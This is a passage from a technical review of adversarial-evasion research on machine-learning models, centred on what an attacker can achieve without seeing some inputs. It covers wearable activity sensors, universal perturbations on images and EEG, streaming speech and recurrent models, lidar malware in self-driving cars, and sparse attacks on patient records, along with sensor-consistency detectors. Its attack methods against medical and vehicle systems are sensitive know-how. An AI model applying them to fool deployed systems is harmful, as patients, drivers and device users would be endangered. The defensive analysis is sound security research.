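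Eykholt and colleagues criticise the study for assuming that a nurse or doctor could know so much. Thirty percent of a week's log is nearly 25,000 accesses. They cite a survey in which physicians saw an average of 20 patients a day, or 140 over a seven-day week. In the hospital's data, the average user appears in only about 16 accesses a week. Even if they knew some of what their colleagues were doing, a typical attacker would probably know far less than the 10% at which the attack stopped helping.

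They also doubt that medical staff could get full access to the detection model. Someone in the IT department might have both the model and the log, but could probably bypass the detector.

The experiment may still exaggerate the value of seeing the whole log, because the attacker with partial knowledge plans as though the known part were complete. A more careful attacker would estimate the missing accesses, or choose covering accesses that score well above the threshold. That margin would be similar to the safety allowance a blind attacker needs in the linear model. Xu and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, so part of the loss may come from ignoring the uncertainty.

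### Not knowing that an input exists

Suciu and colleagues report the largest apparent effect. They tested an evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker knew everything about the classifier, but only 3% or 7% of the time when the attacker had limited "feature knowledge". Little of this drop can be due to the attacker lacking live readings.

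To limit feature knowledge, Suciu and colleagues cropped the edges of the images. The attacker trained a substitute model on the cropped images and used it to design the perturbations. The researchers then restored the edges and gave the complete images to the real classifier. The attacker's model therefore had no inputs for the outer pixels, which is a stricter limit than not knowing their values.

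Other experiments in the same paper help to separate the causes. Each row below summarises one or more sets of 100 attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything, can change the whole image | 80% | 0.026 |
| Knows everything, can change only the central 62% | 80% | 0.026 |
| Knows all the pixels but uses a substitute model | 10–20% | 0.027–0.035 |
| Doesn't know about the outer pixels and uses a substitute model | 3% and 7% | 0.070 and 0.054 |

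Losing write access to the edges made no difference. Using a substitute model lowered the success rate from 80% to between 10% and 20%, even though the attacker still saw the whole image, so most of the drop comes from not having the real model. Leaving out the edges accounts for the remaining few points of the drop and for perturbations roughly twice as large.

Even this remaining effect came mainly from the attacker's substitute model working differently from the target. The values of the missing pixels can explain very little of it. The digits in this dataset sit in the middle of a blank background, so the outer pixels are nearly always the same. An attacker who knew they existed could have filled them in as blank and almost always been right.

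The paper is unclear about how much of the image each crop removed. It says that cropping frames three and six pixels wide removed 32% and 62% of the image. On a standard image of 28 by 28 pixels, those frames would remove about 38% and 67%, leaving about 62% and 33%, so the published percentages look like the shares that remained. If so, the attack's success rate fell, as one would expect, from 7% when the attacker knew the central 62% of the image to 3% when the attacker knew only the central third.

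The attacker also could not notice the problem, because the attack appeared to succeed 67% and 86% of the time on the substitute models trained on cropped images. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is a promising defence. Their results support this when the attacker doesn't know the features exist, but not when only the features' current values are hidden.

Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know that the glucose app's model uses insulin doses would build a substitute model without them and might misjudge which false readings would fool the real one.

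## Experiments on wearable sensors the attacker must estimate

An attacker who knows a model uses a certain sensor but can't read it can still estimate its readings. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, studied how far such estimates can replace the real readings. Their target was a neural network that identifies a person's activity from three body-worn devices.

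| Device | What it measures | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | acceleration, electrical activity of the heart | 5 |
| Right wrist | acceleration, rotation, magnetic field | 9 |
| Left ankle | acceleration, rotation, magnetic field | 9 |

The data came from MHealth, a public dataset in which ten people perform 12 activities, such as standing, walking, cycling and lifting their arms. The devices take 50 readings per second, and each model input covers ten seconds. Kurniawan and colleagues trained the model on data from eight of the people and attacked it with data from the other two.

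The attacker can read and change the ankle device's nine channels but can neither read nor change the other 14. The attacker knows the model completely and wants it to predict a particular wrong activity, such as jogging when the person is standing.

The ankle sensor is a good one for an attacker to control. A model that used only the ankle sensor recognized each activity at least 88% of the time, while a wrist-only model recognized walking 53% of the time and a chest-only model recognized standing 48% of the time.

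### The estimator and the generator

Like the glucose attacker, this one needs a value for every channel to predict how the model will respond. Earlier attacks of this type assumed that the attacker could read them all. Kurniawan and colleagues replaced the missing readings with guesses, in four steps:

1. The attacker trains an estimator on complete recordings of other people. It takes the ankle readings and guesses the wrist and chest readings that go with them. During training, a second network tries to tell the guesses from real data, and the estimator improves until it can fool that network.
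2. The attacker records the victim's ankle readings and runs them through the estimator. The result is a full set of 23 channels, of which nine are real and 14 are guesses.
3. The attacker uses this data to train a generator, a network that takes ankle readings and produces a perturbation. Training adjusts the generator until the model, given the altered ankle readings and the guessed wrist and chest readings, reports the activity the attacker wants.
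4. During the attack, the generator reads the live ankle channels and alters them. The estimator has already done its job, because its guesses shaped the generator.

A real attacker could gather the recordings for the first step by buying the same devices and wearing them.

### Three levels of knowledge

Kurniawan and colleagues compared three attackers. The first trained the generator on the true values of all the victims' sensors, so it needed no estimator. The second used an estimator built from five people's data, and the third used one built from three people's data. The table shows the estimators' squared errors on the two victims.

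| True activity | Five people | Three people | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 20.00 | 35.61 | 78% |
| Jogging | 22.71 | 35.52 | 56% |
| Lifting the arms | 22.30 | 28.54 | 28% |
| Walking | 21.75 | 25.38 | 17% |
| Standing | 25.57 | 28.18 | 10% |
| Average of all 12 activities | 22.33 | 30.08 | 35% |

Each of these errors is a sum over channels that measure different things, and the paper doesn't report how much those channels normally vary. We therefore can't tell whether an error of 20 is small, or convert it into a correlation like the ones in the earlier calculation of how much a related signal helps the attacker.

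When the attacker had true values for training, it succeeded more than half the time for every pair of true and false activities. Every attempt to make arm lifting look like knee bending worked, while making jogging look like running was much harder. Success rates were lower with the five-person estimator and lower still with the three-person one. Kurniawan and colleagues show the rates as heat maps and give no average for each attacker, but some of the drops were large. With the three-person estimator, most attempts to make arm lifting look like jogging or jumping failed, though attempts to make it look like walking still usually succeeded.

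### No attacker read the other sensors live

All three attackers had the same live readings, writable channels and knowledge of the model. They differed only in their recordings (H in the formula for the five resources). Even the best-informed attacker used the true wrist and chest values only to train the generator, and couldn't see those sensors during the attack. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing how hidden channels usually behave, rather than of seeing them during the attack.

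An attacker cannot learn everything about the wrist from the ankle, however good the recordings are. A person's ankle hardly moves when they stand still or when they lift their arms. The ankle-only model missed 12% of the standing data, and 11% of what it classified as arm lifting was something else, which suggests that it confused the two. Even an ideal estimator would be unsure which the person was doing, whereas an attacker who could read the wrist sensor would know.

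For an attacker trained on true values, reading the other sensors live could add less than 50 percentage points to the success rate, because that attacker already succeeded more than half the time on the hardest pair. For arm lifting and knee bending, it could add nothing. The attacker with the three-person estimator had more to gain, but better recordings would have provided much of the same benefit.

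However, the best-informed attacker may have had an unfair advantage. Kurniawan and colleagues trained the generator on the two victims' data and don't describe setting any aside for testing. If they tested it on the same data, the generator could have learned which wrist readings accompanied a particular stretch of ankle readings, which would give the attacker nearly the same information as reading the wrist sensor live. But the generator went through the training data only once, so it probably didn't memorize much.

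The comparison also lacks a weak baseline attacker, such as one who fills in every hidden channel with its average value, so we can't tell how much of the three-person attacker's success came from the estimator. The paper doesn't report the size of the perturbations either, so we can't tell whether better estimates allow smaller perturbations.

### Why some false activities need accurate guesses

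Kurniawan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out why walking was easier to fake than jogging. This method divides the model's score for an activity among the input channels. It gradually moves the input from a neutral baseline to its actual values and adds up each channel's effect on the score along the way.

Without an attack, channels from several devices contributed to the model's output for every activity. The attacks produced very different patterns because the generator had learned to get the desired output from the model, whether or not the false readings resembled the real activity.

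When the attacker with the three-person estimator made arm lifting look like walking, the ankle channels had the largest effect on the result. The attacker could read and change all of those channels, so poor guesses about the wrist and chest did little harm to the attack. In some other attacks, the true wrist and chest readings contributed heavily to the false result. The attacker had found ankle readings that changed how the wrist and chest readings affected the model's output, much as one channel reversed the effect of another in the multiplication example. In such attacks, an attacker who guesses the wrist and chest readings wrongly will choose the wrong ankle readings.

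The accuracy of the guesses can't explain why walking was easier to fake than jogging. In both cases the person was really lifting their arms, so the estimator had the same task, with an average error of 28.54. The difference must come from how the model recognizes each false activity or how well the generator learned to imitate it. Kurniawan and colleagues plot the contributions for only four attacks, all starting from arm lifting, so their explanation may not hold for the other activities.

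An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can choose an activity that the ankle sensor alone can make the model predict, but one who needs a particular wrong answer is more likely to need the other sensors.

### Attacks through other devices

In *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023), Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues repeated the attack through each of the three devices. This time they trained the generator on complete recordings of the eight other people and used no estimator. The averages below come from the success rates they published for each of the 132 pairs of true and false activities.

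| Device the attacker controls | Average success | Pairs with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 83% | 17 |
| Wrist | 53% | 48 |
| Chest | 43% | 64 |

The attacker did much better with the ankle device than with the wrist device, even though both have the same number and type of channels. Switching devices changes both what the attacker can read and what they can falsify, so the table doesn't show which matters more.

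In 2022 the success rate of the ankle attacker with the victims' true data never fell below half, but here 17 pairs failed completely. Recordings of the victim may help an attacker more than recordings of other people. However, Kurniawan and colleagues had also modified the model and now counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the false activity a probability above 60%, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

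The same laboratory at Osaka University had first tried the idea on images, in *On an adversarial example attack by partially monitoring and tampering input features* (Tsunoda, 2021). Tsunoda found no suitable public sensor data, so he used images of handwritten digits and divided each into nine blocks to stand in for sensors. The attacker knew the model and its training images but could read and change only one block of the image under attack. The table shows how often changing each block alone made the model classify a 1 as a 7.

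| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.7% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 0.6% | 98.9% | 19.9% |
| Bottom | 0.4% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Tsunoda tested 810 combinations of block, true digit and false digit, and lists 24 with success rates above 70%. Eighteen of them used the central block, which reveals a lot about the digit and strongly affects the model. Ten had 1 as the true digit, perhaps because a 1 is usually a single stroke, so the attacker can easily guess what the hidden blocks contain.

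### Finding the falsified device

Kurniawan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an attacker without access to the other sensors may send readings that don't match theirs. This happened in the water systems, where replaying readings from some of the sensors often made an attack easier to detect. They didn't test for this mismatch on the wearable devices. Their 2023 detector checks for a different inconsistency, between the model's outputs with and without a given device.

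For this, they trained a version of the model that can ignore any chosen device. When data from the remaining sensors isn't enough to identify the activity, the model can give several activities a high probability. Training penalized it 20 times as heavily for leaving out the true activity as for including a wrong one.

Suppose a person is standing, but false ankle readings make the model report jogging with 95% probability. The detector reruns the model, leaving out each device in turn. If the probability of jogging stays high without the wrist or chest device but drops to 2% without the ankle device, the detector flags the ankle device.

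With suitable settings, the detector missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on at most 6% of normal data. At a 6% rate, a system that checked each ten-second stretch once would raise a false alarm about every three minutes.

Kurniawan and colleagues also report that the detector flagged 92% of the falsified sensors, and that 72% of the sensors it flagged were false. The first figure is puzzling, because their results for individual pairs are nearly all 100% and average over 99%. The second figure is much lower in some cases, such as 22% when the attacker used the chest to make lying down look like knee bending. We would expect 22% if the detector flagged all 23 channels when only the chest's five were false. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2024) later published a journal version under the same title.

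Tsunoda's earlier detector for digits worked similarly but had a third verdict, "suspicious", for cases where the remaining blocks allowed more than one digit.

| Verdict | 240 attacks | 100 normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 212 | 1 |
| Suspicious | 26 | 40 |
| Normal | 2 | 59 |

With only its "attack" verdicts counted, the detector caught 88% of attacks with 1% false alarms. An operator who also investigated the suspicious cases would catch 99% of attacks but would face alarms on 41% of normal images.

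### Blindness is not what gives the attacker away

Kurniawan (2024) combines these experiments in the thesis *Network Forensics of Ransomware and Sensor Integrity in Machine Learning* and argues that the attacker can't avoid this inconsistency. Once the detector ignores the ankle sensor, the attacker can't affect the result by tampering with that sensor. If the wrist and chest sensors are enough to recognize standing, the model will report standing.

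The argument depends on what the attacker can change, so it would apply equally to an attacker who could read the wrist and chest sensors live but not falsify them. These detection results therefore don't show that an attacker who can't observe every sensor is easier to detect.

An attacker who could read the wrist and chest sensors live might still avoid this detector by waiting until those sensors' true readings fitted both the real activity and the false one. Removing the ankle sensor would then change the result very little.

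The published tests don't include an attacker who tries to evade the detector. The detector examines only activities whose probability exceeds a threshold. Kurniawan and colleagues counted an attack as successful at 60% or above but set this threshold at 70% in one test, so an attacker who aimed for 65% might succeed without the detector examining the false activity. The operator also has to know which devices an attacker might control together. If the ankle and wrist devices both send false data and the detector removes only one at a time, the other can sustain the false result.

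### When the remaining sensors can't tell

*Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020) found that attacking one sensor was enough to fool a model that combines colour and thermal images, so having several sensors doesn't by itself protect a model. The detector adds protection only if the remaining sensors can identify the activity without the falsified device.

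Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, proposed a measure of this called criticality. For a device g, a true activity i and a false activity j,

C(g, i, j) = the average probability the model gives to j, without g, when the true activity is i.

A value near 0 means the other devices can rule out the false activity. A value near 1 means they can't, so an attack through g would leave almost no inconsistency to detect.

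| Device removed | True activity | False activity | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | Walking | Climbing stairs | 0.91 |
| Ankle | Climbing stairs | Walking | 0.21 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Standing | 0.97 |
| Wrist | Standing | Sitting | 0.05 |

Most pairs had values close to zero, so the three devices overlap enough to expose most attacks. For the other pairs, Kurniawan and colleagues recommend adding sensors until the important activities can be told apart even when any one device is left out.

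The wrist results conflict with the detection experiment. A criticality of 0.97 implies the detector should usually miss a wrist attack that makes sitting look like standing, but in 2023 it found the falsified sensors every time. When the attack makes standing look like sitting, the criticality is only 0.05, yet the detector found only 79% of the falsified sensors. Two models trained on the same data may rely on different sensors, which could explain the conflict. If so, an operator would have to measure criticality on the model in use, and again after retraining.

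Once the detector has identified a false device, the system can work without it. In the 2023 tests, the model still included the true activity among its answers about 99% of the time, whichever device Kurniawan and colleagues removed. Its answers were sometimes less specific. For example, without the ankle device, only 71% of its reports of stair climbing were correct.

Overlap between sensors can also help attackers. If the ankle and wrist sensors each reveal what a person is doing, a defender needs only one of them, but an attacker who reads only the ankle sensor can make a good guess at the wrist sensor's readings. Adding more overlapping sensors would make attacks easier to detect without making the hidden readings much harder to estimate.

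## Experiments in which the attacker cannot see the current input

Even the least informed attacker in the wearable experiments could read the ankle device while falsifying it. Other researchers have studied attackers who can't see the values they change, either because they prepare a single change in advance or because they must act before the values arrive. Some attackers can see the current values but not the rest of the scene or what comes next.

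### One change for every input

A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every input to make the model misclassify most of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such changes exist for image classifiers. The attacker computes the change from sample images beforehand and doesn't need to see the images under attack.

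Write k(x) for the label the model gives to input x. An attacker who can see x looks for the smallest change that works on that input:

minimise ‖d‖₂ subject to k(x + d) ≠ k(x).

A blind attacker instead sets a maximum size ξ and looks for one change v that works on nearly all inputs, allowing for a small share δ of failures:

find v with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The attacker chooses a tailored perturbation d after seeing the input x, but has to choose a universal perturbation v before seeing it. At any given size, the best universal perturbation can't succeed more often than the best tailored ones, because extra information never makes an optimal attacker less successful.

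To find v, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went through the sample images one at a time. If the current v didn't fool the model on an image, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that did, added it to v, and shrank the result back to the permitted size. They repeated this until v fooled the model on enough of the samples.

The test covered six networks and 50,000 images not used to compute the fixed change v. No pixel could change by more than 10, on a scale where the brightest pixel in an image averages about 250. Adding v changed the label of 94% of the images for the most vulnerable network and 78% for the least vulnerable. An attacker who could see each image could therefore have raised the success rate by at most 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the network, with changes of this size.

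When an attacker cannot see the image, the size of the change needed can rise more than the success rate falls. A fixed change has to be large enough to work on images that are hard to attack, much as the blind attacker in the linear example had to prepare for a bad case. In a related experiment on defences, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the direction of v but used the smallest multiple that fooled the model on each image. An attacker who did this would use the image only to choose the size of the change.

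The blind attacker also lost the choice of target label. The universal perturbations moved most images into a few "dominant" labels, which the method determined. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. This would help to explain why blindness hindered the attacker so little. If the same large region lies in roughly the same direction from most images, the attacker doesn't need to know which image the model is receiving.

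A model with only two outputs can be harder to attack without seeing the input. If its score is linear, the fixed change v shifts every score by the same amount, so it can turn low predictions into high ones or high into low, but not both. When low and high predictions are equally common, v can fool the model at most half the time. This limit doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the glucose app to predict high glucose, because raising the reading raises almost every forecast. As in the power-grid attack, the attacker has to be able to add to the reading, not just replace it.

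An attacker who can't see the input relies on recordings and knowledge of the model, though they may not need much of either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues normally used 10,000 sample images, but 500 were enough to compute a perturbation that fooled one network on more than 30% of new images. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the study's five other networks on 54% to 74% of images.

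Recent medical models have the same weakness. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed one faint noise pattern using a single model of tissue images. The unadjusted pattern lowered the accuracy of the models they tested by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points on a dataset they hadn't used to design it. On another dataset, the accuracy of KimiaNet, a model with a different architecture, fell from 93% to 47%. The pattern didn't favour any particular wrong diagnosis, so the attacker also couldn't control which one the model made.

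### When a tailored change comes too late

Unlike a tissue image, a live signal may end before an attacker can compute a change tailored to it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) let a person control a device with brain signals. Electrodes on the scalp record the signals, and a neural network classifies short segments called trials, which lasted one to two seconds in these experiments.

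Earlier tailored attacks on the same kinds of network needed the complete trial to compute the perturbation, which was too late to alter the signal. A universal perturbation is ready before the trial begins. According to Liu and colleagues, the attacker can add it at any point without knowing when the trial started or how long it will last. An attacker could therefore carry out the blind attack on live signals like these, while the tailored attack remains a theoretical upper limit.

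Liu and colleagues also gave the blind attacker a choice of target. Their method treats v as a set of adjustable numbers and minimises

average of loss(x + v) over the recorded trials + α × penalty on the size of v,

while keeping v within a fixed maximum. The number α sets how heavily size counts. To make the model report a particular wrong label, such as foot movement when the person is imagining moving a hand, the loss falls as the model becomes more confident in that label. The attacker prepares a separate perturbation for each label they might want.

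This method did better than the DeepFool-based one, with smaller perturbations. Since both attackers are blind, the improvement comes entirely from a better search.

*Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) describes another attacker who can choose the result without seeing the current input. The targets are spellers, which let people type by looking at characters on a screen while a computer analyses their brain signals. The attacker adds a ready-made template to the signal according to the character they want. In one example, the speller typed N when the user had chosen Y.

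### Seeing the past but not the future

When a model's input arrives as a stream, an attacker may have seen everything so far but still have to alter values that haven't arrived. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a system that recognizes ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go". The attacker listens as someone speaks and adds short bursts of noise to the rest of the word. The longer the attacker waits, the more of the word they hear, but the less of it they can still alter.

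Each recording lasted about one second, and the attacker added five 0.01-second bursts, which together covered about 5% of the recording. The attacker chose only when to add each burst. Gong and colleagues first searched the whole recording for the five times at which bursts would most reduce the model's confidence in its original answer. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices using only the sound heard so far.

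| Attacker | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Has the whole recording | 90.5% |
| Has heard only the past | 43.5% |

Most of the halving in success rate probably has a cause other than hiding the future. Even after hearing the full recording, the network preferred times that differed from those of the search by 0.1091 seconds on average. In the real attack, where it had to commit early, the average difference was 0.1135 seconds, only about 4% more. Gong and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the network's imperfect imitation of the search, made worse because the search could give different answers for the same recording.

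These figures measure timing error rather than success, so we can't use them to work out exactly how much of the 47-point gap is due to missing information. Gong and colleagues' attack clearly beat random noise, but they didn't compare it with the best fixed schedule of five bursts, which would be a universal perturbation. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the attacker gained from hearing past audio.

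### Guessing what comes next

*Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) gives the attacker more information. The attacker sees the current input before changing it and knows the model completely, so only later inputs are hidden. Those inputs matter because the models are recurrent, like the glucose forecaster, so a change made now also affects their later outputs.

They compared four attackers:

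- The greedy attacker considers only the model's current output.
- The random-future attacker fills in later inputs with randomly chosen past data.
- The predictive attacker uses a second neural network to forecast the next inputs.
- The clairvoyant attacker sees the whole sequence in advance, which is impossible in practice.

The tests covered six datasets, including hourly hospital records for predicting death and accelerometer readings for identifying people by how they walk. In the classification tasks, success was the share of time steps at which the model gave the label the attacker wanted. At the largest perturbation size tested on each dataset, the predictive attacker achieved 98% of the clairvoyant attacker's success on average, and the random-future attacker achieved 93% of the predictive attacker's. The greedy attacker's success, calculated from the published averages, was about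 71% of the clairvoyant attacker's.

The attacker therefore lost very little by not seeing future inputs, provided the attack took into account that more inputs would follow. Even random data in place of those inputs let the attacker estimate how the current change would affect the model later. The predictive attacker could also still choose the target labels, including different labels at different times.

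Attacks based on poor forecasts can still do harm. Joe and colleagues mixed random values into the predicted inputs and measured the attack's success again, with the perturbation size fixed for each dataset.

| Data | Normal forecasts | Degraded forecasts | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 85% | 80% | 52% |
| Accelerometer | 34% | 25% | 28% |

The paper says that the attack with degraded forecasts still beats the greedy one. This isn't true for the accelerometer data, where the attacker would have done better to ignore the forecasts. Looking further ahead also stopped helping once the forecasts became unreliable.

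Not knowing the model reduced the attack's success much more than not seeing future inputs did. When the attacker had to train a substitute model, success in the classification tasks averaged 63% of the level achieved with the real model. The attack was also too slow to keep up with some sensors. It took 0.03 seconds per step on hospital records, which arrive hourly, but 0.25 seconds on a driving camera that produces a frame about every 0.03 seconds. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it in advance.

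Joe and colleagues also rebuilt the attack by Gong and colleagues and tested it on their own data. It was 24% to 94% as effective as an attack that sees the full sequence, while the predictive attack was 88% to 100% as effective. This supports the view that poor imitation limited the voice attack more than the inability to see future input did.

### Deciding which moments to attack

Knowing future items matters more if the attacker can alter only a few and has to choose them as they arrive. In *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the attacker wants k successful attacks in a stream of n items and must decide whether to attack each item before seeing the next. The paper treats this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and has to accept or reject each immediately.

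In the classic secretary problem, with one job and many candidates, the optimal strategy finds the best candidate about 37% of the time. An employer who could see the whole list first would always succeed. One who knows only how candidates' scores are distributed can succeed about 58% of the time. Good recordings give an attacker similar knowledge of the distribution, as in the attacks on state estimators that reversed only the largest innovations.

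*INTARG* (2026) applies the same idea to a forecasting model that receives continuous data. The attacker knows the model, stores only a limited number of recent readings and may alter a set share of time steps. They attack when the model's confidence in its output passes a threshold.

### A lidar attacker who doesn't know the scene

A self-driving car's lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points showing nearby surfaces. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), first released as *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy*, studies malware that controls this one sensor.

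The malware can read and falsify the lidar's data but can't read the cameras or the driving software. It has no advance information about the sensor's height or what is on the road. It can change a point's distance but can adjust its direction only slightly.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested attacks that ignore the surrounding objects and attacks that first look for them in the lidar data. In the simplest attack, a false object appears ahead and rushes towards the car. In the best scene-aware attack, the malware finds a real object and moves its points closer or further away. The table shows the share of scenes in which each attack made the car perceive a danger that wasn't there, first for 36 scenes from the KITTI dataset and then for 135 from nuScenes.

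| Car's design | False object, scene ignored | Real object moved |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 97% / 100% | 65% / 67% |
| Lidar and camera | 56% / 36% | 60% / 57% |
| Lidar and camera, with a check for disagreement | 25% / 22% | 35% / 41% |
| Lidar and camera, each estimating 3D positions | 3% / 2% | 0% / 0–1% |

When lidar was the only sensor, the scene-aware attack did worse than the one that ignored the scene, probably because it needed a suitable real object 5 to 40 metres ahead, while a false object can appear on an empty road. When a camera was added, the scene-aware attack did better. It led by 21 points on nuScenes but by only 4 on KITTI, which amounts to one or two scenes.

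The false lidar points still match the camera image because they move the object only along the camera's line of sight, and an ordinary camera image shows an object's direction clearly but its distance poorly. The attacker can know this without reading the camera. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which introduced the method, assumed that the attacker knew roughly where the target was. The 2023 malware located targets itself. Its object detector was poor, but it chose a real target 95% of the time by following objects over several frames.

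The safest design in the table also estimates distance from the camera image. Reading the camera probably wouldn't help the attacker much against this design, because the false distance would still conflict with the image unless the attacker falsified the image too.

These results compare attackers who use the lidar data in different ways, not attackers who can read different sensors. The perturbations also differ in kind and size, since some invent an object and others move one. The dataset tests count only false dangers, so they don't measure how well an attacker could hide a real one.

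Replaying recent lidar data in reverse requires even less understanding of the scene. Against systems that use both lidar and camera, it created false dangers in 44% of KITTI scenes and 23% of nuScenes scenes. The replayed data often matches the camera image because cars mostly travel in fairly straight lines, so an object's reversed path overlaps its real one. But the attacker is limited to what the recording contains, and in one case the replayed object changed lanes and posed no danger. In a simulator running Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, a reverse replay made the car hit a stopped vehicle, and a false object made it brake sharply.

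Being unable to see the camera's images hardly hindered the attacker, largely because these cars depend so heavily on lidar. In one tracking system, errors of around 100 pixels in the camera's detections made little difference, while errors of around half a metre in the lidar's detections seriously degraded tracking. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) found the same weakness in a real military-style autonomous vehicle with working cameras. Malware that corrupted only the lidar data could make the vehicle stop, swerve around nonexistent obstacles or hit a real one. The attacker triggered the malware from about 100 feet away, which may be close enough to watch the vehicle and choose when to attack without reading any of its sensors.

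## Experiments that vary how many channels are changed

Part of Elnawawy and colleagues' claim is that an attacker who sees more should need no more changes than one who sees less. Many studies count changes, but most don't test this claim because the attacker always sees the whole input, as in the glucose case study. In others, the attacker can both read and change each channel they take over, which makes it hard to tell which ability helped.

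### How a sparse attack chooses what to change

A sparse attack changes a few values and leaves the rest alone. In an early example, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels. Their attack measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each pixel. For pixel i it calculates two slopes:

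a = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

b = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over every other digit j

Here Fₜ is the score of the attacker's target digit and Fⱼ is the score of another digit. Brightening the pixel helps if a is positive and b is negative, and the attack ranks such pixels by a × |b|. It changes the top-ranked pixel, recalculates the slopes on the altered image and repeats until the model outputs the target digit or the attacker reaches the limit on changes.

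Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues ranked pairs of pixels. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with a total a of 4.5 and a total b of −5.9, for a score of about 26.6.

This attack produced the 4% and 97% figures given earlier. It changed roughly 32 of the 784 pixels on average, and one version set every chosen pixel to full brightness.

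### Why the ranking depends on the other values

For a linear score, each channel's slope is its weight, so an attacker who knows the model can rank the channels without reading any of them. In a neural network, the slopes depend on the whole input.

Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. When the first input is 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When the first input is close to 0, a small change to the second has almost no effect. An attacker who controls only the second input and can't read the first doesn't know whether a tiny change will be enough or whether the attack is hopeless.

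They note that knowing where the model's output changes most steeply makes the search faster and the changes smaller. This is a good reason to expect observation to help, but their attack always started from the true image, so they didn't measure how much worse it would do if the attacker couldn't see some pixels. Their five levels of attacker, like other lists of attacker capabilities, leave out access to the current input.

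They also started the attack from a blank image, and it produced an image for each of the ten digits. So an attacker who can overwrite every pixel, and doesn't have to stay close to the original image, doesn't need to read it. Reading it helps when some channels keep their true values or the attacker has to keep the changes small.

### Patient records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a model that predicts whether a critical-care patient will die in hospital. The model is an LSTM, like the glucose forecaster, and reads 19 measurements, such as heart rate and sodium, over 48 hours, or 912 values per patient. They used 37,559 records from the hospital dataset MIMIC-III.

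The attack minimises

(how far the model is from the wrong answer) + λ × (the sum of all changes, ignoring their signs).

The number λ is the price of a change. At each step the attack cancels changes smaller than λ, so a high price leaves a few large changes and a low price leaves many small ones. To choose among the results, Sun and colleagues used the score

D = √(largest change² + 2 × share of values changed²),

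with each measurement scaled from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. Changing 3% of the values by up to 0.15 scores 0.156, and changing 10% of them by up to 0.05 scores 0.150, so the two are nearly equal. If the 2 in the formula were a 3, the first attack would win clearly, at 0.159 against 0.180. Which attack counts as more efficient therefore depends on how the researcher weighs the number of changes against their size.

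For more than half of the patients whose survival the model correctly predicted, the attack could make it predict death by changing about 3% of the record. That is around 27 values, each changed by at most 0.15. Making the model predict survival for a dying patient was harder. Sun and colleagues count changed values rather than changed channels, so the 27 values could be 27 hours of one measurement or could be spread across all 19 measurements.

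The attack uses the patient's complete record, and some results suggest that an attacker who couldn't see it might choose the wrong measurement or change the right one in the wrong direction. In two sample patients, overstating sodium about eight hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, while overstating it in the final hour could push the model towards predicting death. The best measurements to change also depended on the current prediction. Sodium and carbon dioxide ranked highest for changing it from survival to death, and creatinine ranked highest for changing it from death to survival.

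However, Sun and colleagues also combined the attacks on many patients into a map of the most sensitive measurements and hours, which looked similar in five separate splits of the data. They used the map only for screening, to show clinicians where a measurement error would do the most harm, but an attacker with recordings and a copy of the model could make one too. Comparing an attack that follows the map with one that uses the patient's own record would measure quite directly how much an attacker gains from reading the measurements live.

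### Brain and heart signals

In a sparse attack on a brain recording, the attacker has to choose which electrodes to alter and when. Feng and colleagues' attack, SAGA, uses a mask to mark the values it may change. It then applies projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the model's error and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the size limit. According to *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026), SAGA lowered accuracy by 77.02% on average while changing only 5% of the data.

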